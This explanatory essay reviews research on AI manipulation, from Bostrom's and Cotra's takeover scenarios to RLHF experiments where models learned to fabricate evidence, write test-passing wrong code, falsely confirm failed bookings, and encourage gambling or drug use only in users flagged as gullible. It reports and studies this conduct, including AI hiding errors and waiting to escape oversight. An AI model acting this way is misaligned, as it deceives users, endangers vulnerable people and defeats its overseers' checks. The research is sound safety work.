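A system can keep winning people's approval because training rewarded whatever pleases them, or because their trust serves a goal of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential account of an AI with such a goal in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one of the book's chapters, he listed social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take over the world. The AI would use it to escape human control, win support and get people to do what served its goal. An AI that was good at AI research but bad with people might be able to give itself social skills.

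In Bostrom's scenario, the AI first improves itself, then makes a long-term plan and pretends to be nice while it prepares in secret. It acts openly only when it is ready.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it far exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence might not bring a similar gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's advantage over people to a person's over a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's over a mouse. Applied to persuasion, the objection suggests that some listeners may be hard to persuade however clever the speaker is.

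### What AI can do when told to persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuade, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

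The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

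The debaters were in a good position to do well. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them also received coaching in two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p.

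The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This suggests a fast, well-informed advocate more than one with unusual insight into each listener, like Bostrom's persuader.

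Most of the effect also faded. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few people outside a study would spend 14 minutes on such a conversation.

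The researchers gave the models their goal, so the study measures the skill that deliberate superpersuasion would need, but not whether a model would use that skill for a goal of its own.

Its finding that participants were very bad at noticing false claims matters more for unplanned manipulation. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. A developer who trained a model on how much users felt they had learned could therefore end up rewarding true and false claims about equally.

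### Is it manipulation if nobody intends it?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four dimensions of manipulation, which are easiest to see in the example of the assistant that invents a flight booking.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. The assistant has one here because the false report earns a thumbs-up. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their beliefs or behaviour, and the user can't see the booking error. One way to judge harm, discussed by Carroll and colleagues, is to ask whether the person would have been better off if the system had not acted that way. The user would have been, because they could have booked another flight.

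Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues define a system as intending a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't require consciousness. They suggest checking whether the system adapts when its actions have different effects. Suppose the developer lets users see booking errors but doesn't retrain the assistant. The assistant appears to be planning if it switches to another trick that wins a thumbs-up, but has probably learned a habit if it keeps telling a lie that no longer works.

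Some definitions of manipulation require intent. Susser and colleagues, cited by Carroll and colleagues, define manipulation between people as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. This second definition fits Bostrom's persuader well, but it fits the booking assistant only if winning a thumbs-up counts as a hidden objective.

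The main argument for requiring intent is that "manipulation" would otherwise include accidents. A system trying out random actions might mislead someone once and never do so again. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses intent to separate such chance cases from a systematic pattern. The term may also lead investigators to look for a plan when they should be examining the ratings.

On the other side, Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Baron, who argues that a manipulator need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, and that pursuing an aim while being reckless about the means is enough. The law is also divided, since market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

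Unplanned manipulation, by definition, exists because something rewarded it, so a single random lie doesn't count. The argument about accidents, though good, therefore doesn't apply here. Intent was supposed to distinguish a pattern from an accident, but the history of rewards does that instead. "Manipulation" is therefore a reasonable name as long as the influence also misleads or exploits people. Without that condition, the name would cover a program that chooses the order of maths exercises so that pupils learn more, since that program is also rewarded for changing what people believe.

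Deliberate persuasion need not involve false statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop you from boarding a plane by telling you about real recent crashes.

### Where the two accounts differ

The table sets out what each account implies about a system's behaviour.

| | Unplanned manipulation | Deliberate superpersuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the behaviour | Training made it common because people rated it highly | The agent chooses it as a means to a goal |
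| Target | Whoever gives the approval | Whoever controls something the agent needs |
| Coherence across conversations and systems | Each conversation earns its own rating; separate systems can learn the same habit without any contact | Conversations serve one plan, and copies of the agent may cooperate |
| Behaviour when watched | Unchanged, unless training has linked signs of monitoring with lower ratings | Honest for as long as the agent thinks someone is watching and honesty helps it |
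| Evidence it leaves | A pattern in ordinary conversations that matches what people rate highly | Perhaps traces of planning, but possibly very little until it acts |
| What would stop it | Ratings based on outcomes that people can check | Limits on the agent's access, or removing its goal; penalties may only teach it to hide |

Unplanned manipulation and deliberate persuasion should have different effects on users who disagree. Suppose 500 users support a new power station and rate it 70 out of 100, while another 500 oppose it and rate it 30. An assistant that has learned to please people tells both groups they are right, so supporters move to 75 and opponents to 25. The groups drift apart, but the average stays at 50. An assistant pursuing its own goal of getting the station built pushes everyone toward support, so supporters move to 75 and opponents to 35, and the average rises to 55.

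The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had instructions to argue for one side, and they produced the second pattern. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

If nearly all users like the same falsehood, such as good news about their bookings, unplanned manipulation also pushes everyone in one direction. The comparison therefore works only on questions that divide users. A deliberate persuader might also flatter both sides for months to win their trust. Until it started pushing users in one direction, its conversations would look just like those of an assistant that had only learned to please.

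### How one could turn into the other

A system might also start with rewarded habits and end up with a plan. Christiano saw no sharp line between a broken proxy and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy. In his example in *What failure looks like*, an automated law enforcement system starts seizing resources and defending itself when people discover its bad behaviour and try to shut it down.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how training could produce a system that plans to take control. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on human feedback across a wide range of tasks until it can do scientific research on its own.

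To become that capable, Alex has to understand a great deal about the world, including the people who judge it. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades. Where the judges are mistaken, Alex earns more reward by telling them what they already believe. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, she writes, Alex would probably have scored better by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. She calls this "playing the training game", which means that Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its judges and knowingly ignores what they intended whenever that earns more reward.

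Suppose the judges are right about 990 of 1,000 tasks and wrong about 10, and each task is worth one point. A model that is always honest earns 990 points, and one that always gives the answer the judges will approve earns 1,000. If Magma hires better judges who are wrong about only two tasks, the difference shrinks to two points, but the honest model still scores lower. If the judges are never wrong, the two models tie.

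Cotra accepts that this does limited harm while Alex is in the laboratory, since employees and advertisers behave in much the same way. She worries about what happens once many copies of Alex are doing research faster than people can follow. The judges can then rate only broad results, such as whether profits are rising. At some point, Alex could get higher ratings by taking control of the records, or of the people who keep them, than by doing what the judges want. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, Alex may learn to wait until an attempt would succeed.

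She thinks a takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce a system like Alex, and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She assumed the racing and the basic precautions to simplify the argument, without claiming that either assumption was true.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described a range of ways a system could earn undeserved reward. It might flatter its judges, write code that fools their tests, falsify logs or compromise a server to hide its errors. Each method defeats a more thorough check than the last. If people catch a system compromising a server and give it a low reward, it might learn not to do such things or to make sure that nobody finds out. Christiano thought it was "very unclear" which of the two it would learn.

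### Why a habit might stay a habit

Rewarding a behaviour does not necessarily give a system a goal. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may never act on an incentive, because it has too little data or capacity or because training produces something simpler. The booking assistant may have learned only to follow a tool error with a cheerful confirmation, which requires no understanding of the user and no plans beyond the reply.

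Rating each of an assistant's replies separately also gives it little incentive to learn a plan that takes weeks. However, experiments by Krueger and colleagues showed that selection among whole systems can weaken this protection.

Cotra agrees that Alex might not end up wanting reward, just as people ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige although evolution selected them for reproduction. She finds this only slightly reassuring, because whatever Alex wanted would probably be easier to get without people in control. She also doubts that training naturally favours honest models, since it would have to favour them even where dishonesty reliably gets more reward.

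This answer assumes that Alex wants something beyond the task in front of it. Cotra's scenario partly supports that assumption, because Magma deliberately trains Alex to make creative plans for long-term goals. But a model can plan well for goals it is given without having any of its own. The AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, for example, argued for whichever of ten proposals they were assigned. Cotra argues convincingly that training on approval would reward a model for understanding its judges, but the case that the model would acquire a lasting goal is weaker. Cotra's argument applies best to systems that developers train on long projects and reward for the final results.

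Christiano expected that if these problems were real, researchers would probably get clear experimental evidence of them in advance. Cotra was less hopeful. If researchers train away each bad behaviour they find and then find fewer, the model may have become honest or may have learned what they test for.

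## 2023 to 2026: whether training on evaluators' approval teaches models to mislead

In 2024, Wen and colleagues published a direct test of whether training on approval teaches models to mislead. They compared how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after the training, and reported a large effect. A year later, other researchers found faults in the training that may explain much of that effect.

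### What Sharma and colleagues found in the ratings

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined whether the people who rate answers reward agreement. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer.

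All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in human preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which answer the rater had preferred. It was right about 71% of the time on new pairs, roughly as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

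Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. This fits the weak preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured in the same collection. They also found that the preference depends on how much is at stake. In Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 7.8 points when the user's claim had minor consequences and 16.3 when it had serious ones. In HH-RLHF, the margin fell from 12.5 points for minor consequences to 2.9 for serious ones.

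Sharma and colleagues also tested how optimising for such ratings affects sycophancy, with mixed results. Using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased two kinds. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be the only cause.

Their last experiment used 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the persuasive falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder.

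The experiment shows that people sometimes prefer a well-written falsehood, but not that ordinary training would produce such falsehoods. The researchers prompted a model to write them and picked the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Wen and colleagues tested whether misleading answers would appear without anyone asking for them. They used two tasks with known correct answers. One was QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The other was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 official tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

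The researchers started with two seven-billion-parameter language models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in this same task, and the other was a general reward model that had learned from votes in Chatbot Arena.

The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

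Human evaluators then judged the results. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to read the passage and the model's argument and decide which answer was correct. Ten students with Python experience had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

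Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted (the false approval rate) rose much more.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
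| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first case, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in that case and for 76% and 90% in the other two, so a few gullible people could not account for the increase. The evaluators had not become lazier either, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

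The researchers also ran a control in which they rewarded the models for being correct. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

### How the trained models misled people

The reading model invented evidence before and after training, but before training its inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one example, the question was whether redirecting money to open-access journals would improve publications or increase publishers' funds. The trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with invented quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed because of the statistics.

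The original model also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave its mistakes away. When the trained model was wrong, it argued consistently for its answer and picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support it, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot. Evaluators more often accepted its wrong answers with complete confidence.

The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that could pass all three to five tests an evaluator tried. One of them passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators found the logic harder to follow and relied more on their tests. It made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

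Wen and colleagues attributed these results to "standard, innocuous practices" and reported that a method for detecting deliberately trained deception failed on these models. If the training was standard, the results were strong evidence of unplanned manipulation.

### What the reward model couldn't see

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll questioned the original study's evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which also appeared in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They went through the original code, having planned to extend the experiment rather than criticise it. Carroll had also helped to write the study with the false flight bookings, so he already took the general danger seriously.

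They first repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model and again found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which a model that uses the passage to answer should not do. The starting model that the original team had released also favored one letter, choosing B on 88.5% of questions.

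The code showed that this happened because neither reward model was given the story. Each received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument. It could therefore assess whether the argument sounded right but not whether it was true, so an invented quotation could score as high as a real one.

The language model had seen very little of the story either, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question.

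Suppose a model answers correctly whenever the shortened passage contains the answer, and guesses the rest of the time. It will score

0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 56.5%

The original model was already right about 52% of the time, so it could gain only four or five points by learning to read better, or perhaps slightly more, because even a shortened passage can contain clues. It could gain much more by learning to argue better.

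### The corrected experiment and its limits

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the training. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and justifying the choice afterwards, as the original had. The reward model's new instructions included a check that marked which quotations matched the story word for word.

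Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The reward also rose, so there was no longer any reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward while doing the task worse.

It is less clear which change was responsible. In a further run, the researchers kept the newer model and the instructions but hid most of the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the full story to learn to answer correctly. But the reward hacking did not return, so the newer model or the instructions may have stopped it in the main run. Each run took eight specialised processors about three days, which was too much computation for the researchers to test these changes separately.

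They also tested only one of the three cases in the table. They did not rerun the task-specific reward model, although it had the same blind spot. They found milder faults for programming. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short during training, and the model could write no more than 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

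The most important limitation is that they recruited no human evaluators, whereas Wen and colleagues had measured how often people accept wrong answers. A model can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become more convincing. No published study seems to have shown the corrected model's answers to people.

The gain in accuracy still matters. Suppose the corrected model's errors became as convincing as those in the original experiment with the general reward model. Before training, it would give 51 wrong answers out of 100, and people would accept 46.7% of them, or about 24. After training, it would give 28 wrong answers, and people would accept 70.2% of them, or about 20. People would be fooled slightly less often overall, but each error would be harder to recognise.

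### The original team's reply

The original team disputed that these were bugs, saying they had made the reward models flawed on purpose because real evaluators with little time can't check an answer against a long article. They said they had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor directly rewarded deception. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, though the leading developers may have enough. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

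This is partly convincing, because developers do reward answers that evaluators can't fully check, and a flawed reward is not an instruction to lie. The human evaluators in the experiment could also read the full passage, so the model's arguments persuaded people who had more information than the reward model.

A reward model that never sees the story is a poor substitute for a person who has three minutes to read it, because the person can at least look up a suspicious quotation. The task-specific reward model was trained on human judgements from an earlier study, where the judges had not seen the whole story either but had a tool that checked quotations. The published paper called its method a standard RLHF pipeline and did not discuss the missing story. An easily overlooked table in its appendix shows that the reward model's inputs did not include the story.

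### Training on judges that can see the whole problem

If hidden information caused the whole effect, the effect should disappear when the judge can see everything and the model can learn the task. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a case like this at Google DeepMind, though with an AI judge. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its solution. The judge saw the full question and the full written solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

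Accuracy rose to about 73% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge also became worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the model reached about 77%. This kind of failure can therefore happen even without missing information, when the judge is less capable than the model it judges.

Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to criticise its own solutions in front of the judge. Accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed near that level. But they had to limit the length of the criticism, because in early trials the critic also learned to exploit the judge, winning almost every time by writing at length.

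The judge in this study was a small model that never learned from its mistakes, so the study doesn't show how easily people would be fooled. Neither does *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used the QuALITY questions. In part of that study, a single model argued for an answer before an AI judge. Longer training raised the model's success rate from 36% to 50%, although it quoted less evidence and repeated itself more.

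Two other studies looked at shopping assistants. In *RLHS* (2025), training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while the real benefit to the customer fell sharply. One assistant learned to claim falsely that a product offered 8K video resolution. When the ratings reflected what would happen after the purchase, the assistant said that the product lacked the feature. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. RLHF also increased vague wording, unsupported claims and true but misleading statements.

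With a less extreme flaw in the reward, the effect can be much smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. They chose values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down.

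### What survives of the original result

Nobody in this dispute denies that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues call this "clearly true" and say that it has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they doubt that the original experiment is good evidence about training on paid annotators' ratings, and they think its faults greatly inflated the effect. Nobody yet knows how large the effect on people would be if both the model and the reward model had the information they needed.

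The original result is still useful evidence about a narrower situation, in which a model can't know the answer but gets more reward for sounding right. This can happen when an assistant receives only part of a long document, or when a user asks for a confident prediction that nobody can make. A developer could reduce the problem by rewarding the model for admitting that it doesn't know. Neither answer in the reading task allowed the model to do that.

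Christiano describes systems that understand factories and investments better than the people who judge them and could often tell those people the truth, whereas the reading model invented evidence about stories it had mostly never seen. The mathematics experiment is closer to what Christiano feared, because the model was more capable than its judge and could have learned to solve more of the problems. But nobody has yet repeated the experiment with human judges.

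## 2024: training models on the approval of simulated users

Users, unlike paid evaluators, may have told a model about their jobs, their marriages and their drinking. Williams and colleagues wanted to know what a model would learn to do with that information if a developer trained it on users' clicks. They had other language models play the users, because experimenting on real people with addictions would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

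### An older worry about recommender systems

Micah Carroll, who led the study with Marcus Williams, had earlier worked on systems that recommend content. The worry was that such a system could win clicks by changing what people like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which Carroll wrote with three colleagues, describes how to estimate these changes before a company releases the system. The researchers build a model of how people's choices and interests respond to what they see, then test the new recommender on simulated people based on that model.

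Someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable. The researchers used two reference points: the interests a person started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Penalizing recommenders for moving people away from these "safe shifts" kept people significantly closer to them. The method depends on an assumed model of how clicks reveal interests. Nobody can observe interests directly, so researchers can check only whether that model predicts behaviour.

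Some developers think it is safer to optimise for users' reactions than for a reward model's scores. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a video recommender, argues that a system can exploit errors in a reward model, and that real feedback reduces this risk because it reflects what users prefer. In live tests, training on real feedback raised time spent in the app by 0.30%, compared with 0.27% for training on a reward model. But real feedback doesn't help if people react well to something that harms them.

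### The training loop

In each round, the model under training talked to a batch of simulated users, and a second language model predicted how each user would rate the replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They used this method because language models were very bad at giving only an occasional thumbs-up when asked to. They then updated the model, had the new version talk to more users, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

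The updates used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which takes individual replies marked good or bad and makes the model more likely to write replies like the good ones and less likely to write replies like the bad ones. Unlike ordinary RLHF, KTO doesn't need anyone to compare two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the clicks developers get from users.

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Copies of the same model rated the replies in three of the four settings, and GPT-4o-mini rated them in the fourth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 conversation openings, so the model never saw the same opening twice and couldn't succeed by memorising replies.

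### What the model learned in each setting

In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as gambling, smoking or violence and say they want to give in to it. The model learned to encourage them. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction asks whether she can take medicine from work and sell it to buy more tickets. The trained model calls this a "temporary loan" and advises her on keeping track of the stock so that nobody notices.

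The booking setting covers hotels, restaurants and events as well as flights, and every booking fails. Besides claiming success, the model learned to avoid admitting the failure by sometimes questioning whether the user should make the trip at all, and sometimes asking for more details as if it had never tried to book. Its instructions may have helped it, because they stated that users would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. But they also prohibited giving ticket details that a booking tool had not supplied, so the false confirmations broke its instructions.

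Users in the third setting are unsure whether to do something risky for the first time, such as gambling or skipping their medication. After the model replies, the simulation determines whether the user goes ahead. It makes users who go ahead enjoy the experience, and they tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead much more often. The reward depended on what the user did after reading the advice, so training favoured replies that changed users' behaviour.

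On political questions, the model could infer a user's politics from the wording of the question, and it learned to agree strongly even with extreme views. It had agreed with users fairly often before this training, so the training made an existing tendency worse.

Apart from some of its advice on risky actions, the original model almost always behaved well. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds, which was surprising because KTO can reinforce only what the model writes. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO is good at picking up small differences between harmless replies. For example, the first replies to a gambler might all stop short of recommending gambling, but some will be less stern than others. If these get the best ratings, the next version of the model is less stern on average, and its most permissive replies go a little further.

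### Why 2% of users was enough

In the first therapy experiment every user wanted encouragement, which is unrealistic because many people would prefer a therapist, or a chatbot acting as one, to tell them a difficult truth. The researchers therefore divided the users into a "gameable" group, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and a group whose profiles described them as independent. For example, they told the rating model that a gameable overspender wanted the chatbot to approve of the spending and that an independent one wanted it to tell them to stop.

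Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, from a model trained with 10% gameable users, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. The model tells him to take it when his profile describes him as dependent on the chatbot, but answers the same message by suggesting exercise or meditation when the profile describes him as open to other ways of managing stress.

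A hypothetical example shows why training leads to this result. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are gameable, and they rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and honest advice 3. The other 980 rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8.

| Model's behaviour | Points from 980 other users | Points from 20 gameable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 7,840 | 60 | 7,900 |
| Encourages everyone | 1,960 | 180 | 2,140 |
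| Encourages only gameable users | 7,840 | 180 | 8,020 |

Encouraging everyone would give the model much lower ratings, but encouraging only the gameable users gives the highest total. The gain over honesty is just 120 points in 7,900, which a developer watching the average would hardly notice. The gain matters more because of the selection step, which takes thumbs-up examples from only the top 6.25% of conversations. If the gameable users give the highest ratings, 2% of the conversations can supply almost a third of those examples.

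The model can learn to find vulnerable people without planning to. Each conversation begins with a profile of the simulated user, and each training update makes certain replies more likely after similar profiles. Over many updates, the model comes to reply one way to users described as dependent and another way to users described as independent.

A follow-up test supports this explanation. The researchers replaced the descriptions of gullibility with a favourite colour, red for the gameable users and blue for the others. Half of the users were gameable in this test. Although a favourite colour has nothing to do with being easily led, the model learned to encourage the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had with the original profiles. Williams and colleagues think the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

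Computer security researchers use the term "backdoor" for a hidden trigger that makes a model behave badly. An attacker usually plants it, but here training on the users' ratings created it.

### How good the clues have to be

The profiles made the two groups unusually easy to tell apart. Another version used equal numbers of each and had both groups begin with identical messages, so the model had to distinguish them from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

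With the ratings in the table, and a chance p that a user is gameable, encouragement earns more than honesty if

9p + 2(1 − p) > 3p + 8(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 50%. If half of all users are gameable, any clue pointing that way is enough. If only 2% are, a clue has to be at least 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The researchers had designed profiles that met this standard, but a single remark in an ordinary chat seldom would. A long memory of someone's past conversations might, since many weak clues can add up to a strong one.

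The 2% result shows that having few vulnerable users doesn't prevent manipulation if the model can identify them. In a real product, the model would probably make more mistakes in both directions, missing some vulnerable users and manipulating some users who object. Their objections might discourage the behaviour, or at least bring it to the developer's attention.

### Attempted repairs

Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety data to every round of training, mixing HH-RLHF and another dataset of human preferences about safety with the user feedback. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly, although the models did better on standard safety tests. The safety examples teach a model how to behave in general, but the user feedback still rewards it for making exceptions for certain people.

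The researchers next had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, regardless of the user's rating. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of removing them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of the better ones didn't add up when they were combined.

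In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, after a flight search failed for a traveller nervous about the monkeys in Bali, one trained model planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys.

Suppose a false confirmation earns 9 points, discouraging the user from taking the trip earns 6, and admitting the error earns 3. If the filter removes only the false confirmations, discouraging the trip becomes the most rewarding reply left. The filter's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the call and gave hiding errors as an example of deception. But a suggestion to travel in another season looks like ordinary advice, which makes the deception harder to detect.

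The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings. It removed most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained were much milder than the model's usual output. The model still learned to behave harmfully from these borderline cases. A filter can therefore judge nearly every conversation correctly and still leave a consistent bias towards permissiveness in the ones it approves.

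Other researchers have since tried to train against deception more directly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) mentions rewards that target deception and signals that a model produces by monitoring itself. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes training over whole conversations instead of single replies. These methods are promising for false statements like the invented booking, but they could run into the same difficulty as the filter if a model can keep its ratings up by discouraging or distracting people without saying anything false. The first paper partly addresses this by also studying persuasion that distorts or coerces.

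### Larger models and the limits of simulation

The researchers repeated the training on three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose significantly in all of them. They had tuned this training less, so they expected the results to understate what was possible. A different method, which trained models to imitate only the best-rated conversations, gave similar results but worked more slowly and less reliably. In some cases, harmful behaviour also spread between settings. A model trained only to advise on risky actions consistently lied about bookings when tested on them.

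These checks make it unlikely that the results come from a quirk of one model or method. They don't show that real people would give such feedback, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' tastes into the rating model's instructions. When a rating model rewards encouragement to overspend because its instructions say the user wants it, that doesn't measure how many overspenders want it. The experiment tests what training does if some people rate replies that way.

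Williams and colleagues accept this and argue that a small minority of such users would be enough. This is plausible for the booking lie, since no user can see the error, and for flattery, which some people enjoy. It is less plausible for the setting with risky actions, which the researchers call unrealistic because a harmful choice always leads to a good experience and better ratings. They also relied on Wen and colleagues' experiment for evidence from real people, which now looks weaker than it did in 2024.

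Their conversations were also short. The researchers tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but this was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. They thought better methods would make long-term manipulation more effective, but had no results to show it. The study therefore provides no evidence about the gradual persuasion that worried Wei Dai, where an AI changes someone's beliefs over months or years.

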